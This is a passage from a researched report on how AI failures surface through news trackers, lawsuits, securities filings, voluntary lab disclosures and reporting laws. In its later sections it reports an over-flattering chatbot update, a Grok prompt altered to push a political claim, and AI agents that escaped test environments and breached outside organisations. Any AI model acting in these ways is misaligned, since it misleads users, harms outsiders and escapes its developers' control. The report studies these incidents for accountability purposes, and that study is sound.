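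Fraud has not followed this pattern so far. The AIID search found 13 matching investment scams for 2024 and 21 for 2025, an increase of about 60 per cent. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all types rose by about half over the same period, from about 48,000 to 73,000. The AIID counts are too small for the difference between these increases to mean much, but there is no sign that the press and the volunteers have lost interest in the subject.

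The crash filings nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the distance that self-driving vehicles covered on US roads rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles by Mengesha and colleagues' estimate. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 filings per million miles. A tracker built on news could easily show the increase in crashes, or a spike after one bad accident, but neither its count nor a figure like AIM's share of all AI news would show that self-driving had become safer per mile.

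Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is safer than trusting either count, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. That holds for the preference for English, but the preference for novelty changes over time. If journalists report one chatbot injury in ten this year and one in twenty next year, the number of recorded injuries will stay level even if the real number doubles.

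## Which failures reach the courts

A lawsuit puts a failure on the public record even if no journalist covers it, so court files could reveal private failures that news-based trackers miss. But most harms never become lawsuits, and the obstacles to suing differ from those that keep a story out of the news.

### What a harm needs to become a lawsuit

A failure reaches the courts only if somebody sues, and that person needs an injury of their own, damage they can prove, a defendant with money, and a legal theory that makes the defendant responsible.

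Allmendinger and colleagues point out that harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power, rarely give any one person a legal claim because they affect the public at large. The Turkish news outlets that lost their search traffic are in a better position to sue, since each can measure how many readers it lost and Alphabet can afford to pay damages. They would still need a law that requires search engines to rank them fairly.

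Victims of deepfake scams have an obvious loss but usually can't find the scammer. The platform that ran the fake advertisement has money, but the law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. Scams, the largest group of incidents in the AIID, therefore probably produce few civil suits. A man whose chatbot mistook a blood clot for a pulled muscle knows which company to sue, but he would have to prove that the answer caused him to delay getting care and that the delay made him worse.

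Copyright owners face fewer obstacles. US law lets the owner of a registered work claim damages within a fixed range for each infringement without proving any loss, and Illinois law provides similar damages when companies collect face or voice data without consent. Copyright claims also rest on familiar legal theory. Chelle and Ahmad (2026) find in *How U.S. Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* that courts apply traditional doctrines to AI, and that the law is less stable in cases about speech, privacy and authorship than in those about copyright and discrimination. Lawyers who are paid only if they win have good reason to prefer the familiar claims.

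### Small losses, arbitration and settlement

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. In 2024 British Columbia's online tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The dispute got a hearing because the tribunal handles small claims cheaply, and it became public because the tribunal publishes its decisions. In an ordinary court, a lawyer would have cost far more than the refund. Most people who lose that much through a chatbot's mistake probably complain to the company or give up.

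Consumers with small losses can sometimes sue together in a class action, but many online services' terms prohibit this. OpenAI's terms for US consumers waive class actions and send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. California requires arbitration firms to publish basic data on consumer cases, such as the company's name and the outcome, but that data doesn't describe what a chatbot told its user.

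Arbitration clauses generally bind only people who accepted the terms, so they don't usually cover a novelist whose books a developer used for training or a woman whose face a stranger put into a fake video. Arbitration therefore hides harm to users more than conflicts with outsiders. It has less effect on the gravest failures, because many US states let relatives sue over a death in court even if the person who died had agreed to arbitrate, and minors can often cancel their contracts.

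Private settlements also remove information, because the parties can keep the terms secret, as they did in a leading wrongful-death case mentioned in White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*. A class settlement needs a judge's approval, so its terms become public. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025) could therefore report that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and that the judge had preliminarily approved the deal. No comparable figure exists for the families who settled with chatbot companies.

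Pooling claims after they have ended is one way around this secrecy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database for AI, similar to medicine's Closed Claims Project, which pooled closed malpractice claims. The lessons from that project helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths.

### What the case trackers hold

Trackers of AI lawsuits differ in their totals as much as the incident databases do. George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation (DAIL) held about 260 cases in March 2026, about 40 of them on training generative AI with copyrighted works, according to Dempsey (2026), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. That month, a running list on the specialist blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reached 90 copyright suits (*Master list of lawsuits v. AI*, 2024). The blog's list is broader, since it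 includes a record label's case against the pirate library Anna's Archive. By 29 August, its total had risen to 138 (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States*, 2026).

The consulting firm J.S. Held runs a larger monitor, with 426 cases at the end of June 2026. Its *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) reports 42 new suits in the second quarter, up from 31 in the first, with copyright and content-creator claims in the majority. The firm expects filings in 2026 to more than double the 2025 total, which would require them to keep growing from quarter to quarter. The 73 suits filed in the first half were 86 per cent of the 2025 total, so the same number in the second half would bring 2026 to about 1.7 times that total.

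Some of these cases involve no AI failure. J.S. Held counts xAI's constitutional challenge to Colorado's AI law, and the GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL* database covers disputes over whether an AI system can be an author or inventor. DAIL also follows cases from the first complaint, before a judge has ruled.

An anonymous post on The AI Beacon breaks down DAIL's 49 cases against OpenAI. Authors brought 19, news or media publishers 12, privacy plaintiffs 5 and defamation plaintiffs 2. Four were wrongful-death or defective-design cases in California. The post is weak evidence, but its ranking matches J.S. Held's. The table below combines the post's breakdown with other signs of volume.

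| Type of claim | Sign of volume | Who usually sues | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 138 US suits by late August 2026 | Authors, publishers, record labels | Conflict |
| Privacy and biometrics | 5 of the 49 OpenAI cases, and a wave of class actions over voice-model training in spring 2026 | People whose data or voices a developer used | Mainly conflict, but user-level if a system leaks its own user's data |
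| Discrimination | Individual cases such as *Mobley v. Workday*, over hiring software | Job applicants | Conflict if the bias serves the employer, otherwise a malfunction that harms non-users |
| Defamation | 2 of the 49 OpenAI cases | People about whom a chatbot made false statements | Neither kind, since nobody gains |
| Product liability | About a dozen ChatGPT suits that California grouped together in February 2026 | Users and their families | Mainly user-level |

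Most suits over AI systems concern conflicts among parties. Compared with the conflicts in the AIID, fewer are frauds and more involve a system that serves an organisation at someone else's expense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge let age-discrimination claims over AI hiring tools go ahead, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the legal news service Mealey's reported that people insured by Cigna had asked a California court to let them sue as a class over the company's alleged use of AI to deny medical claims. A slow harm that database editors could not tie to a single event can still lead to a complaint with a date and a named defendant.

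The Press Council of South Africa's *Beyond regulation* describes 500 AI cases from courts and administrative authorities. The largest category, with 92 cases, concerned the legal profession. Intellectual property accounted for 56 and government use of AI for 49. Copyright dominates lists of suits against AI companies but makes up a much smaller share of all court cases involving AI.

### The chatbot death suits

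Litigation covers private failures as well as public controversies. Most copyright suits are public controversies, but the wrongful-death suits began with private conversations that relatives discovered only after a death.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, the death that Jiao and colleagues coded in their study of children. She alleged negligence, defective design and deceptive practices. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and, as the law firm Jones Walker notes, declined at that stage to treat chatbot output as categorically protected speech. Families in Texas had filed a similar case in December 2024. According to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, the parties in that case told the court on 6 January 2026 that they had reached a settlement that would probably resolve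 similar cases too. Character.AI and Google have since settled several suits, and in none of them has a jury decided whether the chatbot caused the harm.

OpenAI faces a larger number of suits. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. In February 2026 California coordinated roughly a dozen related suits as a single proceeding. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Tracking Tech-Related Litigation* (2026) describes its tracker as focused mainly on federal courts, so it could miss many of these California suits. A further federal suit, filed against Google in March 2026, alleges that Gemini instructed a user to take his own life.

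These suits are still a narrow selection of user-level failures. Almost all concern a death or a serious injury, and many of the users were teenagers. Few lawyers would take the case of someone who became more isolated because of a chatbot but then recovered.

The way lawyers write complaints also affects how a coder would classify the failure. Raine's parents later amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, which allows them to seek punitive damages. Plaintiffs therefore have an incentive to argue that the company knew of the danger and put its own interests ahead of the user's, whether or not the allegation is true. A coder would then classify a user-level failure as a conflict.

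Other suits concern people whom a user hurt. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's safety failures had contributed to violent incidents. A murder-suicide led to two more suits against OpenAI, one in state court and one in federal court. A suit labeled "product liability" therefore can't be counted as a user-level failure without checking who died.

Trout and colleagues see the worst incidents becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to the wrongful-death suits of 2025 and 2026. But chatbot use also grew enormously in those years, and that alone would make rare outcomes more likely to appear somewhere.

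### Invented citations

The largest collection of AI failures from the courts is a database of decisions in which generative AI had produced false material in a court filing, usually citations to cases that don't exist. The cases themselves were about other matters. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, began the database in April 2025, and it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). That is more than five times J.S. Held's total for AI litigation of every kind.

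An early entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim in which two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They stood by the cases when challenged, and in June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

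Outside court, usually only the user sees a chatbot's false answer. In a lawsuit, the opposing side has good reason to look up each citation, a non-existent case is easy to expose, and the judge's response is normally public. Ordinary court proceedings therefore detect and record errors, which would otherwise depend on a victim or reporter.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October 2026 and found that 885 of 1,492 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving self-represented litigants are the clearer user-level failures, because the person who trusted the tool also bears the consequences. In October 2026, for example, Mealey's reported that an Oregon appeals court had fined one such litigant $250 for three invented cases. When a lawyer makes the mistake,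 it may also harm a client who never chose to use AI.

Sometimes the user is the court itself. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that contained a non-existent decision and fictitious witnesses because a law clerk had used AI. The appeals court removed the judge from the case in October 2026. The litigants bore the risk of the error, so the failure harmed non-users.

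Charlotin's database suggests how many user-level failures the AIID leaves out. Robert reports 435 new cases for the second quarter of 2026, while the AIID added only 19 incidents between May and July in its entire category of errors in legal, journalistic and official documents. If editors gave every case in Charlotin's database its own incident ID, the AIID would more than double, and user-level failures would become the majority under the crosswalk. The division between the two kinds of failure depends heavily on which institutions check for errors and publish what they find.

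The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He also thinks the problem is not major, given how few cases there are. Earlier growth was steep. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025.

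Better models are a plausible explanation for the lower count, but decisions from recent months may also not have been added to the list yet, and judges may have stopped remarking on an error that no longer surprises them. A shift toward errors that are harder to detect would also lower the count. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were misrepresentations of real ones and 20 per cent were false quotations. A judge's staff can spot an invented case with one search, but they have to read a real case to find that it was misdescribed. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the recorded count will fall faster than the number of errors.

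### One event, several entries

Garcia's son died in February 2024, and her complaint, the judge's ruling and the settlement brought the death back into the news over almost two years. The table below shows how four records treat cases that return to the news in this way.

| Record | What it counts | Two suits over one event |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | The event, with later reports added to its ID | One incident |
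| The pooled dataset of Allmendinger and colleagues | An event or ongoing episode, including later suits and investigations | One incident |
| AIM | A cluster of news articles, collected over four days | Possibly a new entry for each round of coverage |
| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | Each copyright case filed, even if a court later combines it with others | Two cases |

Under the AI Incident Database's rule, many reports can count as one incident. The database's *Large language model developers* lists 45 reports under one ID for the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account before the shooting without alerting the police.

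Copyright counts can grow without any new grievance. The blog's list has a separate entry for *Carreyrou v. OpenAI*, which a court split off from a case against Anthropic. Class actions combine many grievances into one entry. The authors' suit against Anthropic counts once, although the settlement covers hundreds of thousands of books. Arbitration clauses prevent many users from bringing class actions, so their claims can't appear even as one large case.

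A count of cases therefore does not measure the number of events or victims. To find out how many people chatbots had harmed, someone would have to read the complaints, group those about the same event and count each victim once.

### What court files can prove

Court files are usually better evidence than news reports for the cases they contain. Each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. In cases about chatbots, the evidence may include the conversation itself. J.S. Held describes experts who reconstruct system logs, rerun the user's prompts and work out which version of a model was in use. Such work could show whether a company knew about a fault or tuned a chatbot to keep a user talking, which incident coders can rarely tell from a newspaper article.

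Most of this evidence emerges only if the case lasts long enough. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove the allegations in a complaint at the start, and a ruling that lets a case proceed means only that the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true. The Character.AI settlements ended cases before a trial could test the families' account, and a settlement isn't an admission. The word "allegedly", which the AIID uses often, is accurate for these incidents and may have to remain permanently.

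Even Charlotin's entries, where a judge has already dealt with the error, often omit which system caused it. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT was the most common, but the named tools also included products sold for legal research. These entries can't be used to compare the tools' reliability, especially without figures for how much lawyers use each one.

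Court files also cannot show how often a failure happens. Nobody knows how many filings contained invented citations that no one challenged. There are at most a few dozen death suits, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that millions of conversations are handled badly each year. Litigation occasionally produces data that could show how common failures are. In the copyright cases in New York, the court ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A sample of that size could show how often users receive false or dangerous answers, but the publishers obtained it to look for copies of their articles, and confidentiality rules keep it from the public.

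## What companies disclose and what regulators receive

Companies that run AI systems learn about many failures that never reach a newspaper or a court. They describe some of these to investors and some to the public, and recent laws require them to report a few of the worst to regulators.

### Matching incidents to securities filings

A company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe its material risks in its annual report. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold its shares. The SEC and shareholders can take legal action over misleading statements, so companies have more reason to be accurate in these filings than in a press release.

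Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later cause. They pooled 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM. A language model read the records and news articles for each incident, identified the organisations that had provided or deployed the system, and assigned one of the 24 risk types in MIT's seven domains. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (kappa 0.92).

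The team then collected 18,229 filings that 328 of these organisations had made between 2015 and September 2026. They found 7,495 passages about AI in the risk sections, and the model classified 2,367 of them as disclosing a type of AI risk. Because the incidents and passages were labelled with the same set of categories, the team could check whether a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before an incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

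Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and in 1,901 of those the company filed both before and after the incident. OpenAI, TikTok, Anthropic and X are missing because they don't file, although OpenAI has more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The table shows the four possible outcomes for the matched incidents.

| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before | Risk type disclosed after | Incidents | Example |
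|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Alphabet had warned investors about "harmful content" before Gemini told a student to die |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snap named no AI harm until after its chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible image of its own in August 2023 |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's next annual report no longer had a passage on privacy lawsuits, for reasons unrelated to the incident |
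| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018 and put 24 workers in hospital |

"Covered" means only that the company had mentioned an incident's general type, and the filing may contain nothing about the event itself. Alphabet's warning, for example, was one item in a list of general AI risks published more than nine months before the Gemini incident. Two language models independently reread 94 covered incidents, and each judged that the matching passage described the harm in 89 of them. But almost half of those passages described the company's AI as a whole, or a different system.

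Two months after the glitch, Snap issued a new warning to investors that its AI products might produce harmful, misleading or biased output. In the same passage, it described an investigation of My AI by the UK's data protection regulator, which may have influenced the warning more than one strange image did.

### Why filings mention malfunctions more than harms to society

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of the 796 system failures, but for only 2 per cent of the 169 social system harms. None of the 65 incidents of harm to the information ecosystem had a matching disclosure.

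Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to financial materiality, the principle that companies need to disclose only the risks that matter to investors. A carmaker whose driver-assistance system fails may face a recall, lawsuits and lost sales, but a company whose AI system helps to spread disinformation may lose nothing, because the harm falls on the public at large. The wording of the filings supports this explanation. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in domain 7 (AI system safety, failures and limitations), the passages described harm only to the company, such as liability or lost revenue, and did not mention the people its system might hurt.

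A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by luck. To measure this, the team shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, a thousand times. Luck alone would have produced advance disclosure for 54 per cent of system failures, compared with the actual 62 per cent, and for 29 per cent of social system harms, compared with the actual 1 per cent. Companies therefore anticipated system failures only a little better than chance, and disclosed social system harms far less often than chance would predict. The same gap appeared within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type in advance for 66 per cent of its system failures and for none of its social system harms.

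The size of the gap depends partly on how finely the study divides risks. Alphabet wrote in its filing that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but the coders did not count this as disclosing harm to the information ecosystem. They did count a brief mention of "inaccuracies" as disclosing false information. When the team matched by MIT's seven broad domains instead, the share of social system harms with no disclosure fell from 98 to 58 per cent, while the share for system failures stayed at 33 per cent. When they counted any mention of AI harm, the shares were 33 per cent for social system harms and 20 per cent for system failures. Companies therefore disclosed harms to society less often at every level of detail, but the gap was widest under the finest matching, which gave disclosure rates of 67 per cent for system failures and 2 per cent for social system harms.

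The team also observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company little or whether the company left out an expensive one. Some system failures fit the theory badly. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, even when their systems had injured workers or failed users. Perhaps a single incident is too small to matter to investors in companies of that size.

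Supporters of double materiality want companies to disclose serious harm to other people even if it costs the company nothing. The study supports either this approach or fines large enough to make such harm a financial risk. The SEC has declined to write special disclosure rules for AI.

The 67 and 2 per cent are not rates for user-level failures and conflicts among parties, because system failures include crashes that injured bystanders, and social system harms are a small part of all conflicts. Disclosure of individual risk types is more mixed. Companies disclosed the risk type for about 58 per cent of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, which are conflicts, and for between 36 and 45 per cent of incidents of over-reliance and unsafe use, which mostly harm users. Tesla warned investors about drivers' use of its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap said little about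 the equivalent risks of their chatbots. The devaluation of creative and skilled work, another conflict, was also among the best-disclosed types. This fits the pattern in the courts, where copyright owners have the easiest claims to bring. A company seems more likely to disclose a risk if a user or an outsider can make it pay for the harm.

### How the need for a filing changes the sample

Matching incidents to filings changed their mix. Malicious actors and misuse (domain 4) account for 43 per cent of the 9,001 pooled incidents but 8 per cent of the 1,901 matched ones. Domain 7's share rises from 13 to 30 per cent.

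Of the 3,828 misuse incidents in the pooled set, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer. A fact-checker can show that a video of a politician is fake without knowing which tool made it, whereas the brand involved in a car crash or a chatbot's wrong answer is usually known.

Missing names account for less than half of the misuse incidents lost in matching, though. The other 2,122 misuse incidents name somebody, but only about 150 of them reached the matched sample. Most of the rest must involve actors that don't file with the SEC, such as private AI companies, political groups or criminal operations. Overall, about 4 per cent of misuse incidents could be compared with filings, against roughly half of the incidents in domain 7.

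Deepfake scams and political fakes dominate the news-based trackers but are almost absent from a sample that depends on companies' filings, where malfunctions of well-known products take their place. This runs against the claim that disclosure favours public controversies. However, these malfunctions aren't the private failures that the trackers miss, because every incident in the study came from a tracker.

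The 43 per cent is also higher than the 35 per cent share that misuse had in the older version of the AIID tracker. AIM supplied two-thirds of the pooled incidents, so misuse probably makes up a larger share of AIM now than it did in the data that ended in October 2024. The comparison is rough because different coders produced the two figures.

### Filings that report a particular incident

Companies rarely tell investors about specific AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies themselves had reported 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

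A smaller study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), reached almost the same result. Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026. They excluded 398 that named only generic or individual actors, 400 whose organisation they could not identify with confidence, 243 involving private companies, and a few others. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's filings over the next 12 months and classified the most specific mention they found.

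| Most specific disclosure in the next 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla call the 300 incidents in the last two rows the "disclosure shadow". To check their search, they read in full every relevant filing for 40 of these incidents and found no missed disclosures.

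Chincholikar and Chawla found that 97.7 per cent of incidents were missing from filings, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered about half. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies defined disclosure differently. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a warning about the same type of risk, while Chincholikar and Chawla counted only a mention of the event or its legal consequences. If Chincholikar and Chawla's smaller study had counted general warnings, its disclosed share would be 93 per cent. If it had counted only warnings that matched both the technology and the harm, the share would be about 30 per cent. The larger study's 50 per cent lies between these figures.

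Most of the seven incidents outside the shadow had large costs or formal legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in losses when it closed a business that had bought houses at prices set by an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge for Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. Other cases involved lawsuits or regulators, including one over General Motors' Smart Driver programme, whose data on customers' driving reached insurers.

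These seven cases are spread across different kinds of failure. Zillow lost money as the user of its own algorithm, Cruise's best-known accident injured a pedestrian, and the driving-data case was a conflict of interest between General Motors and its customers. The gaps in disclosure are more informative. Chincholikar and Chawla found no specific disclosure for any of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI, the group closest to everyday failures that affect users, or for any of the 70 involving misinformation or harmful content.

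### The growth of general warnings

General warnings about AI have multiplied, while specific reports have stayed rare. The Conference Board (2025), a business research organisation, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) gives the 2024 figure as 58 per cent and reports that the companies worried most about damage to their own reputations. Disclosure has also grown beyond the largest firms. A Maastricht University study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), found AI risks in the filings of 43 per cent of companies in 2024, seven times the share in 2022, according to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*.

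British annual reports show the same pattern. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. They judged the discussion substantive in 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports, about one in ten of those that mentioned the risk. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm that had occurred.

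Companies have added more warnings about AI, but few of these followed incidents of their own. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times a company first disclosed a type of AI risk, and only 6 per cent came within a year after an incident of that type at the company. Of the 972, 94 per cent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share of matched incidents with no disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, largely because companies were listing more possible harms.

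US law gives companies a reason to keep these lists general. Shareholders can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but a company may mislead them if it describes a risk as hypothetical after the event has happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this. Broad wording that covers both past and future problems is less risky.

Readers may learn little from a change in the wording of Meta's filings. In January 2026, Meta wrote that its AI projects "may introduce" vulnerabilities that it had not fully mitigated. In the report it filed on 30 April, it wrote that they "have introduced" them. Hackers had begun using Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts thirteen days earlier, but the report's security passages do not mention the attack, and the change in wording may be unrelated to it.

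*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, as it did for cybersecurity incidents in 2023. Its examples include systematic model failures, major service outages and errors that a company must correct for many customers. Such a rule would bring some user-level failures into the filings, but only those that affected many people at once. A fake video made with a company's tool would rarely qualify.

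### What AI laboratories report voluntarily

Private AI companies make no such filings, so the public learns about their incidents mainly from what they choose to publish. Some of these reports describe misuse, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's regular accounts of scammers, hackers and propaganda networks whose access they have cut off. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations. Other reports describe failures of the companies' own systems. OpenAI has also estimated how many users talk to ChatGPT about suicide, but that is a product statistic, not an incident report.

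| Disclosure | Who was harmed | Kind of failure | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on misuse | Targets of the scams, hacking and propaganda | Conflict | The company's own monitoring |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of an over-flattering model, April 2025 | Users | User-level | Users' public complaints |
| xAI's explanation of Grok's political replies, May 2025 | Users who had asked about something else | Mixed | Users' public complaints |
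| OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of agents entering outside systems, 2026 | Outside organisations | Malfunction that harmed non-users | Another company's report, then internal reviews |

The companies' monitoring partly explains why so many reports are about misuse. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated classifiers that screen users' requests and the system's replies for content that breaks company policy, and slower checks of stored conversations. These tools are good at catching users who ask for help with a scam. They are much less likely to flag a plausible but wrong answer about leg pain, because neither the question nor the answer breaks a rule. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

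Misuse reports carry less of the legal risk that discourages companies from contributing to the AI Incident Database (AIID), because they show the company stopping an attacker. Voluntary reporting therefore seems to lean towards conflicts among parties.

### The over-flattering model and the Grok prompt

Companies rarely document user-level failures in detail, but OpenAI did in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas, and within days OpenAI restored an earlier version.

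OpenAI described the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause was not obvious even to the company. It had made several changes to training, including new ways of using feedback from users, and concluded that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the flattery.

The harm fell on users, but the case could be classified differently depending on its cause. People often reward answers that please them, so training on their ratings can favour approval over accuracy. If OpenAI had accepted this because pleased users come back more often, the case would be a conflict between the company and its users. OpenAI said it had made a mistake. Outsiders cannot check this without the company's records of how it trained the model and why it approved the update.

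Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions that xAI gives its chatbot Grok so that it would provide a particular response on a political topic. Grok then raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users could not see the instructions, so they would have seen only a malfunction. The change to the instructions showed that someone had tried to make the chatbot serve their own purpose at the expense of its users.

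Ezell and colleagues argue that public incident databases lack this kind of evidence because contributions are voluntary and the information is sensitive. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. These records are meant to help investigators find the causes of incidents, but they would also help coders tell a user-level failure from a conflict among parties.

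### Agents that entered outside systems

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. By November, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) referred to dozens of such incidents.

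The best-known disclosure began with an outside victim. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced a break-in on 16 July 2026. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test, and it published a technical report in August. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Without Hugging Face's announcement, the public might have learned of the April breaches much later or never, but the timing doesn't prove this.

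These incidents belong in MIT's domain 7 because the systems acted against their developers' intentions. Like the 2018 Uber crash, they would count as mainly user-level under the crosswalk, although the people harmed were outsiders who had not agreed to a test. The developers using the agents suffered mostly embarrassment. If trackers add dozens of break-ins to domain 7, the user-level share will appear to rise even though none of the new victims is a user.

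### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents. The table compares them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A small number of large developers, from 2027 |
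| What triggers a report | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | A loss of control or unauthorised access to a model that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in ways that raise that risk | The same events as in California |
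| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | National authorities, or the EU AI Office for general-purpose models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A state office |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models. The EU is phasing in the duties for high-risk systems. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100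 people or did a billion dollars of damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

None of the three laws requires companies to publish their reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or share them. In California, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The office had not yet released its official reporting system when Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* appeared, though it had given companies a contact for reports. California's law requires the office to produce an annual summary from 2027, with identifying details removed. Outsiders should therefore eventually see totals for the state, but only for very rare events.

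### Whether routine failures qualify

None of the three laws requires a company to report a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer that makes a user lose an afternoon or a job application. In Europe, a provider of one of the largest models might have to report the case of the man whose chatbot mistook a blood clot for a pulled muscle, because the Act covers serious harm to health that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". The provider would first have to hear about the case and consider the link reasonably likely. California's SB 53 would not cover the same injury, because the developer had not lost control of the model and the harm was not catastrophic. The law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage.

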